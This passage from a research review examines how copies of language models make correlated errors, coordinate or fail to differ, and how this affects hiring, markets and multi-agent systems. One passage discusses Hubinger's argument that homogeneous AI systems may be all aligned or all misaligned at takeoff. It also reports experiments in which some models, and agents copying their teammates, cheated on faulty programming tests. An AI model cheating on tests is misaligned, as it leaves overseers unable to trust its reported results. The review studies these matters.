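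Copies of one model make even more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 14 or 15 small models. On three of its four sets of questions, the correlation between errors was about 0.9 for two answers from the same model and 0.6 for answers from different models. On the fourth, the figures were 0.73 and 0.37. By the formula, 100 copies at 0.9 count as 1.1 independent agents, and 100 different models at 0.6 count as 1.7. Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors of its copies were practically unrelated. Averaging repeated answers from one model therefore reduces the randomness of sampling but doesn't remove the model's average error.

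Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but on different questions. The choice of questions affects the correlation because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

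### When backups fail together

Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for the danger that agents on similar models will be vulnerable to the same inputs or situations. Suppose that each of the five agents in their imagined fraud-detection system misses 10% of fraudulent payments. Only one such payment in 100,000 would get past all five if their misses were independent, but one in ten would, no fewer than with a single agent, if they always missed the same payments.

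Real agents would fall somewhere in between, especially if they have different tasks and see different records. An attacker makes matters worse, because they can find a trick that works on one agent and try it on all the others. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found shared errors without an attacker in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. When three copies of a model observed the same teammate, all three misjudged the teammate at the same time far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

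For a worker and a checker, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p and q, and their errors have a correlation of r, both accept it with probability

pq + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q)).

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% of them when their errors are independent, but 3.7% when the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 reduces this to 2.8%. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.3 reduces it to about 1.7%, so improving accuracy can prevent more shared errors than lowering the correlation.

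Using models from different families may do little to reduce shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 open models, using small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% against 9.8%). With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Kohli also found that models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than others, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers. Kim and colleagues had many more models, so they could detect clearer effects of a shared developer, but those effects were also small compared with the similarity of models in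 general.

A vote among different models can be less accurate than the best of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

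The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found 16 that every model got wrong. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted far fewer. The gap remained when the test included only one model per developer. An operator who needs to know how often all the backups will fail together therefore has to count those failures directly.

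How often all the agents fail together also depends on the task. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 models on six prediction tasks and concluded that the models were similar but seldom all rejected the same person. Both results can be true, because each simulated firm turned away three quarters of its applicants, which makes rejection by all of them more likely.

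### Aligned or misaligned together

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger applied the same reasoning to goals in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020). He asked how similar the AI systems in use will be when AI becomes far more capable. If they are copies of one system, or were trained in much the same way, they will probably all be aligned (meaning that they pursue the goals people intended) or all be misaligned. The alignment of later systems would then depend largely on whether the first advanced system is aligned. People also couldn't count on aligned systems to keep misaligned ones in check, because the two would seldom exist at the same time.

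Readers raised several objections. One asked why a developer couldn't turn an aligned system into a misaligned one through further training. Another expected developers to use similar learning methods but end up with quite different trained models. A third thought systems would vary most before anyone knew how to align them, because developers would try new methods until one worked, and others would then copy it. A fourth suggested instead that similarity depends on whether developers believe they have solved alignment, so rival armies that saw no danger might build similar systems with the same hidden flaw.

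They also disagreed about warning signs. One commenter accepted that a sudden jump in abilities would leave fewer small failures to alert people before a large one, but saw no reason why similar alignment should make such a jump more likely, because the abilities of a population of systems can grow as gradually as a single system's.

The studies of shared errors support Hubinger's argument only indirectly, since a model's mistakes about facts don't reveal its goals. Vaid's experiments provide more direct evidence. Some OpenAI models often cheated in them and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so models from two leading developers can differ sharply in at least one kind of misconduct. However, a test with faulty programming problems may not predict the behavior of much more capable systems.

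The argument is stronger for copies, which have the same weights and so the same tendencies. But copies don't necessarily misbehave at the same time. In Vaid's teams, whether an agent cheated depended heavily on what it had seen its teammates do, so a population of copies can contain both honest and cheating agents.

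## When does acting alike help a population, and when does it hurt?

Shared mistakes make votes and backups less useful, but similarity can also help. If two agents lose contact and each has to guess where the other saved a file, they are more likely to guess right if they think alike. But if each then picks one part of a program to search for bugs, thinking alike leads both to search the same part and leave the rest unsearched.

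### Games that reward matching or differing

Acting alike helps in a coordination game, where two players each choose an answer without talking to each other and both win a point if the answers match. It hurts in a divergence game, where both win a point if the answers differ.

A player's expected payoff is the chance of winning the point. As Ballestero and colleagues note, this equals the agreement rate in a coordination game and one minus the agreement rate in a divergence game. The two copies in the first section that finished "Time is a ..." agreed 65.1% of the time, so each would average 0.651 points in a coordination game and 0.349 in a divergence game. If they spread their answers evenly over the twelve words, those averages would be 0.083 and 0.917. Copies with the same input and no randomness always win the coordination game and lose the divergence game.

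In theory, differing is easier than matching. A player who picks one of the 26 letters at random will differ from the other player 96% of the time, whatever the other player does, and match 4% of the time. People beat chance at matching because some answers stand out. In a game that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960, two people win if they choose the same side of a coin, and they usually succeed by choosing heads. Having an obvious answer doesn't help if they have to choose different sides, because neither knows who should choose heads.

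### How language models play

Ballestero and colleagues had 16 models and a set of people play both games. They used the same twelve questions they had asked without a reward, such as naming a city or a color. The table gives the agreement rates.

| Players | When matching pays | When differing pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 52% | 8% |

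Pairs of copies of the same language model were more than twice as good as pairs of people at making the same choice. When the task rewarded different choices, 27% of the copy pairs failed, compared with only 4% of the human pairs. Pairing two different models removed most of this disadvantage but made it harder for them to match.

The models did respond to the rewards. With no reward, copies agreed 58% of the time, or about 45% of the time when told to think thoroughly. Both games included that instruction, so the 45% figure is the better baseline. Measured from 45% instead of 58%, the reward for matching increased agreement by more, and the reward for differing reduced it by less.

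Results varied widely between models. Copies of Gemma3-27B agreed 93% of the time when they were rewarded for differing, slightly more often than with no reward. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 85% of the time when rewarded for matching and only 12% when rewarded for differing, so a model can adapt despite a strong shared prior. The five models best at differing were all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

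#### What the models wrote before answering

These written steps show that most models understood the games. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the main strategy in each text without being told which game it came from. When the game rewarded matching, the most common strategies were to predict what the other player would find obvious and to look for an answer that stands out as unique. When it rewarded differing, the models mostly looked for obscure answers, or for answers the other player would not think of as the obscure choice.

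Sometimes this reasoning led the models to a different answer. When asked for any positive number, they gave the number 1 in 5.8% of cases without a reward for matching and in 78.8% of cases with one.

The reasoning changed much more than the results did. The share of texts with a suitable strategy rose by 68 percentage points in each game, while agreement rose by 14 points when matching was rewarded and fell by 31 when differing was rewarded. Good reasoning helps less when the goal is to differ, because both copies reason in the same way. If each decides that Paris is too obvious and picks the same small town in Mongolia, both lose despite following a sensible strategy. The models could list plenty of valid answers on request, so the problem wasn't a lack of options.

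Telling models that the other player was an identical copy hardly helped either. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, models told this wrote more about choosing at random, but agreement in the divergence game fell by only two points.

Coordination that benefits the players can also harm everyone else. If the pricing agents of two rival shops both settle on the same high price, the shops benefit but their customers pay more. Ballestero and colleagues therefore see the models' skill at matching each other's choices as a possible problem for competition law.

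### Two firms and one algorithm

Employers who compete for the same people can also benefit from differing from one another. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a more accurate algorithm can leave its users worse off even when it doesn't fail.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and each candidate would be worth the same to either firm. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make random errors independently. The algorithm makes fewer errors, but it gives both firms the same ranking. A randomly chosen firm hires first and takes the top candidate on its list. The other firm then takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

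Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. An evaluator ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. (These figures come from the Mallows model, one of the paper's two models of ranking errors. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a factor of 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

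| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The firm gains by using the algorithm whatever the rival does. Its average rises from 62.1 to 64.1 if the rival keeps its evaluators, and from 61.4 to 61.9 if the rival uses the algorithm. The rival faces the same choice, so both firms adopt it. Each then averages 61.9, slightly less than the 62.1 they would get if both kept their evaluators.

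Whichever firm hires second bears the loss. With the algorithm, the average value of the first firm's hire rises from 71.4 to 73.9, while the second firm's falls from 52.7 to 50.0. About half of that drop occurs because the first firm now takes the best candidate more often. The rest occurs because the second firm has to accept the runner-up on the same list, whereas an independent evaluator would have evaluated the remaining candidates again.

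#### When the paradox occurs

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold:

- **Preference for the first position.** If two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on the same list.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if its rival used a less accurate ranking.

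In the proof, an algorithm gradually improves. At first it is only as accurate as an evaluator, and a firm whose rival uses it would rather keep its own evaluator, because a independent assessment is useful. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would rather switch. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well on average with either. But by the second condition, the firm's evaluator would give it a better result if the rival used an evaluator too, so at that accuracy both firms would do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. A very slight further improvement leads both firms to adopt the algorithm, though they would still be better off if neither did.

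The paradox occurs only if the algorithm is better than the evaluators, but not by too much. In the example with three candidates, the algorithm must put the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a more accurate algorithm, both firms gain from sharing it.

The conditions do not always hold. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model of ranking, a firm whose rival has hired the top candidate does equally well on average whether it hires the runner-up on the same ranking or the top remaining candidate on a new, equally accurate one. Sharing an algorithm therefore does no harm in this model. With 15 candidates and one specific distribution of errors, a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate independent one.

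The losses in the paper's examples are mostly small. In one with three candidates, the firms' total falls by about 4%. In another with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that the loss has no general limit, because a bad hire can do a firm more harm than good. They left open how large the loss can be under more restrictive assumptions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies that question in a closely related model and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad".

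### Is sameness the problem, or lost information?

Ballestero and colleagues give a hiring example in which the algorithm is no more accurate than the alternative, which makes the harm from acting alike easier to see. There are 1,000 applicants, half of them highly productive, and two firms with 250 jobs each. Each firm has an AI agent that can read either the applicants' CVs or their letters, but not both. Either source gives a score of 1 for a highly productive applicant and 0 for anyone else, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If both agents read the CVs, they make the same errors, but if one reads the letters instead, its errors are independent of the other's.

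When both agents read the same source, 69% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 73% when the agents read different sources. The sources are equally informative, so the difference comes entirely from whether the agents' errors coincide.

The two firms hire more highly productive people when their lists differ, because neither has to go as far down its list. If both firms have the same list, they compete for the same people and must make offers to the top 500 to fill all 500 jobs. If their lists differ, each firm can fill its jobs with offers to only about its top 313, because most of those people have no offer from the other firm. About 364 of the 500 people hired are then highly productive, compared with 346 when the lists are the same.

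Identical lists aren't always worse. Suppose both agents in the example could read both sources and average the two scores. The firms would again have the same list and compete for the same 500 people, but averaging reduces the random error, so 76% of the people hired would be highly productive, compared with 73% from two different lists.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues in general terms, with support from simulations, that when all firms share a ranking based on the average of their separate estimates, they can do as well as firms that each rely on their own estimate, or better. Monoculture does badly in the usual models because the shared algorithm contains less information than many independent evaluators do together. The paper also argues that firms that benefit from independent information will look for it, so the option to share an algorithm can do only modest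 harm. This assumes that firms can tell when their information is no longer independent, which is hard if they buy from different vendors whose products run on the same language model.

The example suggests that the value of a common answer among agents on a shared model depends on the information behind it. If a thousand copies each read a different document and pool their findings, they can have more information together than any one of them has alone. But when they all read the same document, the copies after the first add almost nothing, as the calculations for correlated votes showed.

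### The same person rejected everywhere

Acting alike can hurt applicants as well as firms. An applicant whom one employer misjudges can normally hope that the next will judge them differently, but if every employer uses the same algorithm, the next will make the same mistake.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people get a bad outcome from every decision maker. They measure it by comparing how often this happens with how often it would happen if the decisions were independent:

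homogenization = (share of people whom everyone rejects) / (product of the separate rejection rates)

If three employers each reject half of the applicants and decide independently, 12.5% of applicants would get three rejections. If 25% get three rejections, twice as many, the score is 2. If the employers always make the same decision, 50% get three rejections and the score is 4.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that more people go without a job. In the example with CVs and letters, the score is 2 when both agents read the same source and about 1.06 when they read different ones, but 500 people get no offer in either case because there are only 500 jobs. Of those 500, 154 are highly productive when the agents read the same source, compared with 136 when they read different ones. A score above 1 can also be justified, for example when law firms all reject applicants who have no law degree.

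#### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components makes outcomes more homogeneous. They counted only wrong predictions as bad outcomes, so justified rejections did not count.

The first set of experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. In one, researchers used United States census records to train three separate models, which predicted whether a person had a job, an income above a certain level, and health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or from different random samples of the population. Sharing records usually made it more common for the same person to get a wrong prediction from all three models. Error rates were nearly identical either way, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed this effect. There were exceptions, partly because so few people get a wrong prediction every time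 that the measure is unstable.

The effect was also larger for individuals than for racial groups, where the score stayed close to 1. An audit that compares groups can therefore miss people whom every model misjudges.

The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, starting some from CLIP, a large image model by OpenAI, and others from random weights. The models trained from scratch failed on the same photos more often than those built on CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the small photo collection, and that CLIP's much broader training helped prevent this in the others.

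Among the models that started from CLIP, those that kept its weights fixed and added a small classifier failed on the same photos more often than those that adjusted all the weights, which fits the original hypothesis. But in similar tests with a language model, a method that changed less than 0.1% of the weights led to about as much homogenization as one that changed them all. The number of shared weights is therefore a poor guide to how similar the outcomes will be.

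These experiments used small models that each made one kind of prediction. They show that sharing a component doesn't always make outcomes more alike, but they provide little evidence about agents that run on identical weights and do the same job.

### Evidence from hiring

Four years later, many of the same researchers got access to real decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analyzed about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers. All of the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which had applicants play online games that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each position, it trained a model to recognize people who played like the employer's current staff. On average, the models recommended 58% of applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the others. (These were conventional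 prediction models, not language models.)

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of rejection, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This calculation is rough because some positions are more selective than others, but the study's baseline accounts for that, and more people still went without a recommendation than it predicted.

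The vendor reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so every employer received the same bad results for an applicant who had played badly once. Much of the similarity may come from this shared input, and separate models would not remove that similarity if they all used the same results.

Bommasani and colleagues also checked whether ordinary hiring produces the same pattern, using an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company ignored was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani's team takes this as a sign that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

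The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier study deliberately made its invented applicants about equally attractive, so that only details such as names would affect the response. Real applicants differ in ability, and independent employers would often turn down the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

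Applying more widely would have helped. The vendor ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and each got a recommendation from at least 52. But people usually apply for similar jobs. In a simulation where applicants applied to a realistic range of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

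Rejection rates also differed between racial groups. Across all positions combined, the differences stayed within the four-fifths limit that American regulators use as a rule of thumb. But in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, Black applicants were recommended less than four fifths as often as the most successful group, and 31% of Black applicants had applied to at least one such position.

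In a more recent study by Houser, Wang and Rao (2026), cited by Ballestero and colleagues, language models agreed with each other about CVs more than human resources professionals did. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that correlated biases lead different groups to face total rejection at different rates. It also notes that earlier audits reached different conclusions about whether language models favor men or women, so the direction of a shared bias may depend on which models employers use.

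### Evidence from financial markets

Traders often benefit from acting differently from one another, because if everyone wants to sell at once, there are no buyers. Regulators therefore worry that investors who consult the same model will trade in the same direction.

Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, tested this using the 21 complete ChatGPT outages that occurred during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each outage, the study compared trading in about 2,300 stocks with trading in the same stocks at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

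During the outages, the number of trades by private investors fell by about 6%, which suggests that some of them relied on ChatGPT. Stocks also moved together less. The largest common factor explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, compared with 17.0% normally. Volatility was 9% lower, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed slightly.

Xiaoxue He found that when ChatGPT was available, price falls after heavy selling by private investors tended to reverse within days. The same pattern did not appear for buying. Such reversals are more typical of overreaction. If investors had sold alike because ChatGPT helped them all understand the same news correctly, prices should have stayed at their new level.

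This is some of the most direct evidence that a shared model affects a real market, but the study had no data on what anyone asked ChatGPT, what it answered or which investors used it. A drop in trading may also lower volatility by itself, even if the remaining investors agree just as much as before. The study cites other research in which AI tools made private investors better informed, so the tools could improve individual decisions and still make the whole market less stable.

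In cryptocurrency markets, Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) also found that access to generative AI led to algorithmic monoculture, according to Ballestero and colleagues.

Investors who never copy each other can still trade alike if their "private" advice comes from the same model. The outage study concerns this kind of common cause, so it is compatible with laboratory evidence that language models follow the crowd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models take part in classic experiments on herd behavior, in which traders see both a private clue and what others have done. The models relied mostly on their private clues, although instructions to maximize profit could make them herd.

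If so, adding more investors won't cancel out the errors they share. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) predicts this and finds such shared risk in simulated markets, but doesn't test how the risk changes with the number of agents. It warns that a model can do well in every individual test and still add risk to each system that uses many copies of it.

However, the rules that agents share may matter more than the model they share. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulated automated wealth management and found that spreading clients over more AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making the automated selling rules less synchronized did. If every agent is instructed to sell when prices fall by 10%, they will sell at about the same time whichever models they use.

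### Evidence from bargaining

Instructions can make AI agents act alike even when they run on different models, or differently even when they share one. In an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), people wrote prompts for AI agents that then negotiated for them as buyers and sellers. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the agents' deals varied more than those that people negotiated directly with each other. The likely reason is that each prompt reflected its author's approach to bargaining, such as how hard to push or when to give in.

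This result is consistent with the evidence from hiring and trading, because the set-ups differ in two ways. The negotiating agents had instructions from many people, while an employer's screening agents all have the same instructions. A buyer and a seller also want opposite things, so neither gains simply by matching the other or differing from it. The experiment shows that agents sharing a model can reach different outcomes when the people behind them want different things and tell them so.

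## Can prompts, personas or sampling settings make copies differ?

Copies of a model have the same weights, so an operator can make them act differently only by changing their sampling settings or their input. Sampling settings control how the software draws each token from the model's probabilities, while personas and rewordings change the input that produces those probabilities. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), repeated draws with a fixed input all come from one distribution, but a persona changes the distribution itself.

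### Temperature

At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

The table applies this to the first section's model, which finishes "Time is a ..." with "river" 80% of the time, "thief" 10% and each of ten other words 1%.

| Temperature | River | Thief | Each other word | Agreement between copies |
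|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.02% | 97% |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 1% | 65% |
| 2 | 40% | 14% | 4.5% | 20% |

Temperature raises every word's probability to the same power, so a more likely word always stays ahead of a less likely one. "River" remains the most likely word at any temperature, and a higher setting only shrinks its lead. (The ranking of longer answers can change, because the software applies the setting to one token at a time.) High temperatures also make nonsense more likely, because a real model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at a given point.

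Ballestero and colleagues repeated their games at the lowest and highest temperatures that each model allowed. The highest setting lowered agreement between copies in every condition, which helped them when the game rewarded differing and hurt them when it rewarded matching. The lowest setting did the opposite. At both extremes, people were still better than models at differing and worse at matching. These results cover ten models. Three others, including GPT-4o, produced unintelligible text at extreme settings.

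Some of a model's preferences are too strong for any permitted temperature to overcome. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. On some tasks of this kind, the model's top option was more than a million times as likely as the next. Reducing such odds to 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17. The service allows at most 2, which would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1.

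### Samplers that cut off tokens

Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable by discarding every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. This removes most of the nonsense. Jiang and colleagues tried it with a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2.0. Fewer pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.9, but 81% still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. Min-p removes only unlikely tokens, so the model can still choose the most likely one.

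Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampler is weak evidence about other methods. Some of them had earlier reanalyzed the human ratings that min-p's developers collected, and found no advantage for min-p over ordinary sampling in variety or quality. Jiang and colleagues regard sampling settings as part of the solution, but they worry that users would have to choose and configure them, whereas a change in training would work by default.

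The XTC ("exclude top choices") sampler does the reverse of min-p. When several tokens are likely enough, it can drop the most likely ones. *XTC* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4o to judge texts that Gemma 3 27B wrote with and without it. Both judges found less repetition with XTC, and neither found a change in overall quality, though 24 pairs of texts are too few to rule out a small loss. The judges rated the texts one at a time, so their scores don't show whether copies became less alike.

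A setting that makes copies drop their favorite answers may not make them differ, because copies with the same setting drop the same favorites and may then share the next one. Jang and colleagues saw something similar when they asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%.

### Drawing from a list

Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 models to list 100 valid answers to each question (or every valid answer, for months and letters) and then choose one from the list at random. Two copies that did this agreed 12% of the time, compared with 27% in the original game, which rewarded different answers. The draws were still far from even, since uniformly random draws from identical lists would agree only about 2% of the time.

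When one copy drew from a list and the other tried to be different, they agreed 4% of the time, as rarely as two people playing the game. Giving the copies different procedures led to less agreement than giving both the more effective one.

Ordinary software can make the random draw instead of the model. Jang and colleagues' findings suggest that this would work well, because GPT-4o could describe a distribution it couldn't sample from. They measured error as the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the target distribution. The error was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per call and 0.48 when it worked through a sampling procedure step by step. It was 0.03 when the model wrote out a whole list of draws or the probabilities themselves.

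Information about the other player helped far less. Telling models that they faced an identical copy barely helped them differ, although it led them to write about a third more sentences of reasoning. The same information raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points when the game rewarded matching. Describing the other player as "another person" in the instructions raised agreement by 1.2 points when the game rewarded differing.

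### Personas

Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models personas based on 50 of their human participants, stating gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education. With personas, copies of the same model chose more like people did, but they still matched too often when the task rewarded different choices. Across all pairs, including pairs of different models, personas didn't improve performance when differing was rewarded and made it worse when matching was rewarded.

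A persona may replace one fixed answer with another. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o each survey question 50 times with the same persona, and it gave the same answer every time for 57% of persona-question pairs. Two agents that share a persona will therefore be nearly as alike as two agents with none. Agents with different personas will differ only where those personas lead to different answers.

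Prompts, personas and sampling settings often don't make copies differ. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and country to hobbies and political views, and ran them on eight models. In one test, the personas answered a personality questionnaire that 2,058 people had also answered. For each person, the researchers checked whether any persona's answers were about as close to that person's as the nearest other people's were. Depending on the model, between 6% and 80% of the people had such a match. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 helped little.

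They also calculated how many of the five answer options a population effectively uses, which is one divided by the agreement rate. On moral questions, this number averaged 1.20 for Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model, so pairs of its personas gave the same answer at least 83% of the time on average. All the personas gave the same answer on 17 of the 131 questions. There were no human answers to the moral questions for comparison, and some of this agreement may be reasonable.

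Whether training a model for role-play makes a population more varied apparently depends on the task. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it narrows the population further, and their personality results support this. The share of people matched fell from 47% to 16% for a Llama model and from 64% to 38% for a larger Qwen model. But on the moral questions, the same training widened the range of answers for both models, from 2.99 to 4.27 options and from 1.83 to 3.21.

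The choice of personas matters more than their number. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon (2026) used an evolutionary search to create personas that differ widely from one another. On the test that asks for creative uses of an object, the answers were 78.8% more diverse than without personas, and 98.5% of them were still valid. On requests from the Hivemind collection, the answers were nearly twice as far apart as with random personas. These results are compatible with those of Xiao and colleagues, who asked whether simulated people resemble a real population, which may not matter to an operator who wants varied ideas.

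Personas also seem to make copies differ more when they include instructions on how to act, not only a description of who someone is. In *Does Persona Make LLMs K-pop Fans?* (2026), ten agents chatted during a simulated online concert. Without personas, each posted about 32 messages, one per turn, and they set off cascades of duplicates. With personas, some of which included instructions to react only to certain moments, the number of messages per agent ranged from 9.2 to 31.8 and the cascades stopped. By contrast, *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) gave each of 1,200 agents one of 24 profiles made of simple attributes and had them judge the mood of city photographs. It concludes that such profiles may do more to make agents consistent than to make them different.

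### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about ..." on 12 topics and 15 models. One just added the word "creative". Another asked the model to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective rewording told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

All five wordings made the embeddings more varied on most measures. Effective rank, one of these measures, estimates how many independent directions the embeddings vary in. With the poet wording, it rose from 17.4 to 28.9 within single models, and from 43.7 to 120.2 when the researchers pooled all the models' answers. Longer answers can't explain this, because the poet wording produced the shortest ones.

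New vocabulary and sentence patterns can make embeddings more varied without adding ideas, so the researchers had a language model sort the answers by their core idea. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

Even the drop in the most common idea's share is uncertain, because the share of answers that the model couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. The unclassified answers may be the most original or just the most obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so the rewordings may also have made the metaphors worse.

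An operator can also use variation between prompts by giving each agent its own wording. Jang and colleagues did this with survey questions, randomly changing the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the persona in the prompt. The error against real survey results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces and punctuation had no effect, and a temperature of 1.5 added about a sixth as much variety to the answers as these changes did. The gap between Democratic and Republican personas also moved closer to the real one, so the new variation wasn't just noise.

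### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers, typically five, and the probability of each. The user can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

The reasoning for asking a model for several replies with probabilities is that a heavily tuned model gives the most typical reply to whatever the prompt requests. The most typical joke about coffee is always the same, but a typical set of jokes with probabilities contains different ones. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the 50 US states were close to how often the states appear in a large collection of web text, while direct requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas.

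In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much embedding diversity as direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Readers noticed the difference too, so the gain was visible in the text as well as in embeddings. For jokes, nearly all of it came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found a similar result with questions that have many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all of them covered 93% of the correct ones, compared with 87% for a prompt that asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did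 slightly better with probabilities.

Another result suggests that verbalized sampling varies substance as well as wording. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 math problems and trained smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three math tests before this training. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on problems from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with problems from plain lists and 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling. Such a gain would be surprising if only the wording of the problems had varied.

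The method lowers quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones and lost less quality, so the method may work better with newer models. But a stronger model doesn't always add variety. *PopGen* (2026) used verbalized sampling to invent varied behaviors for simulated partners. When a stronger model did this over several turns, quality rose but diversity fell slightly.

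Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, propose training a second, small model to write a short creative hint for each request, while leaving the answering model unchanged. They trained the hint writer with a small Qwen model, but its hints also worked on four commercial models. The number of distinct answers rose 4.5- to 10-fold, and quality rose slightly. An operator who can't retrain a commercial model could still use this method, though each request would need an extra model call.

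### What an operator of many agents could do

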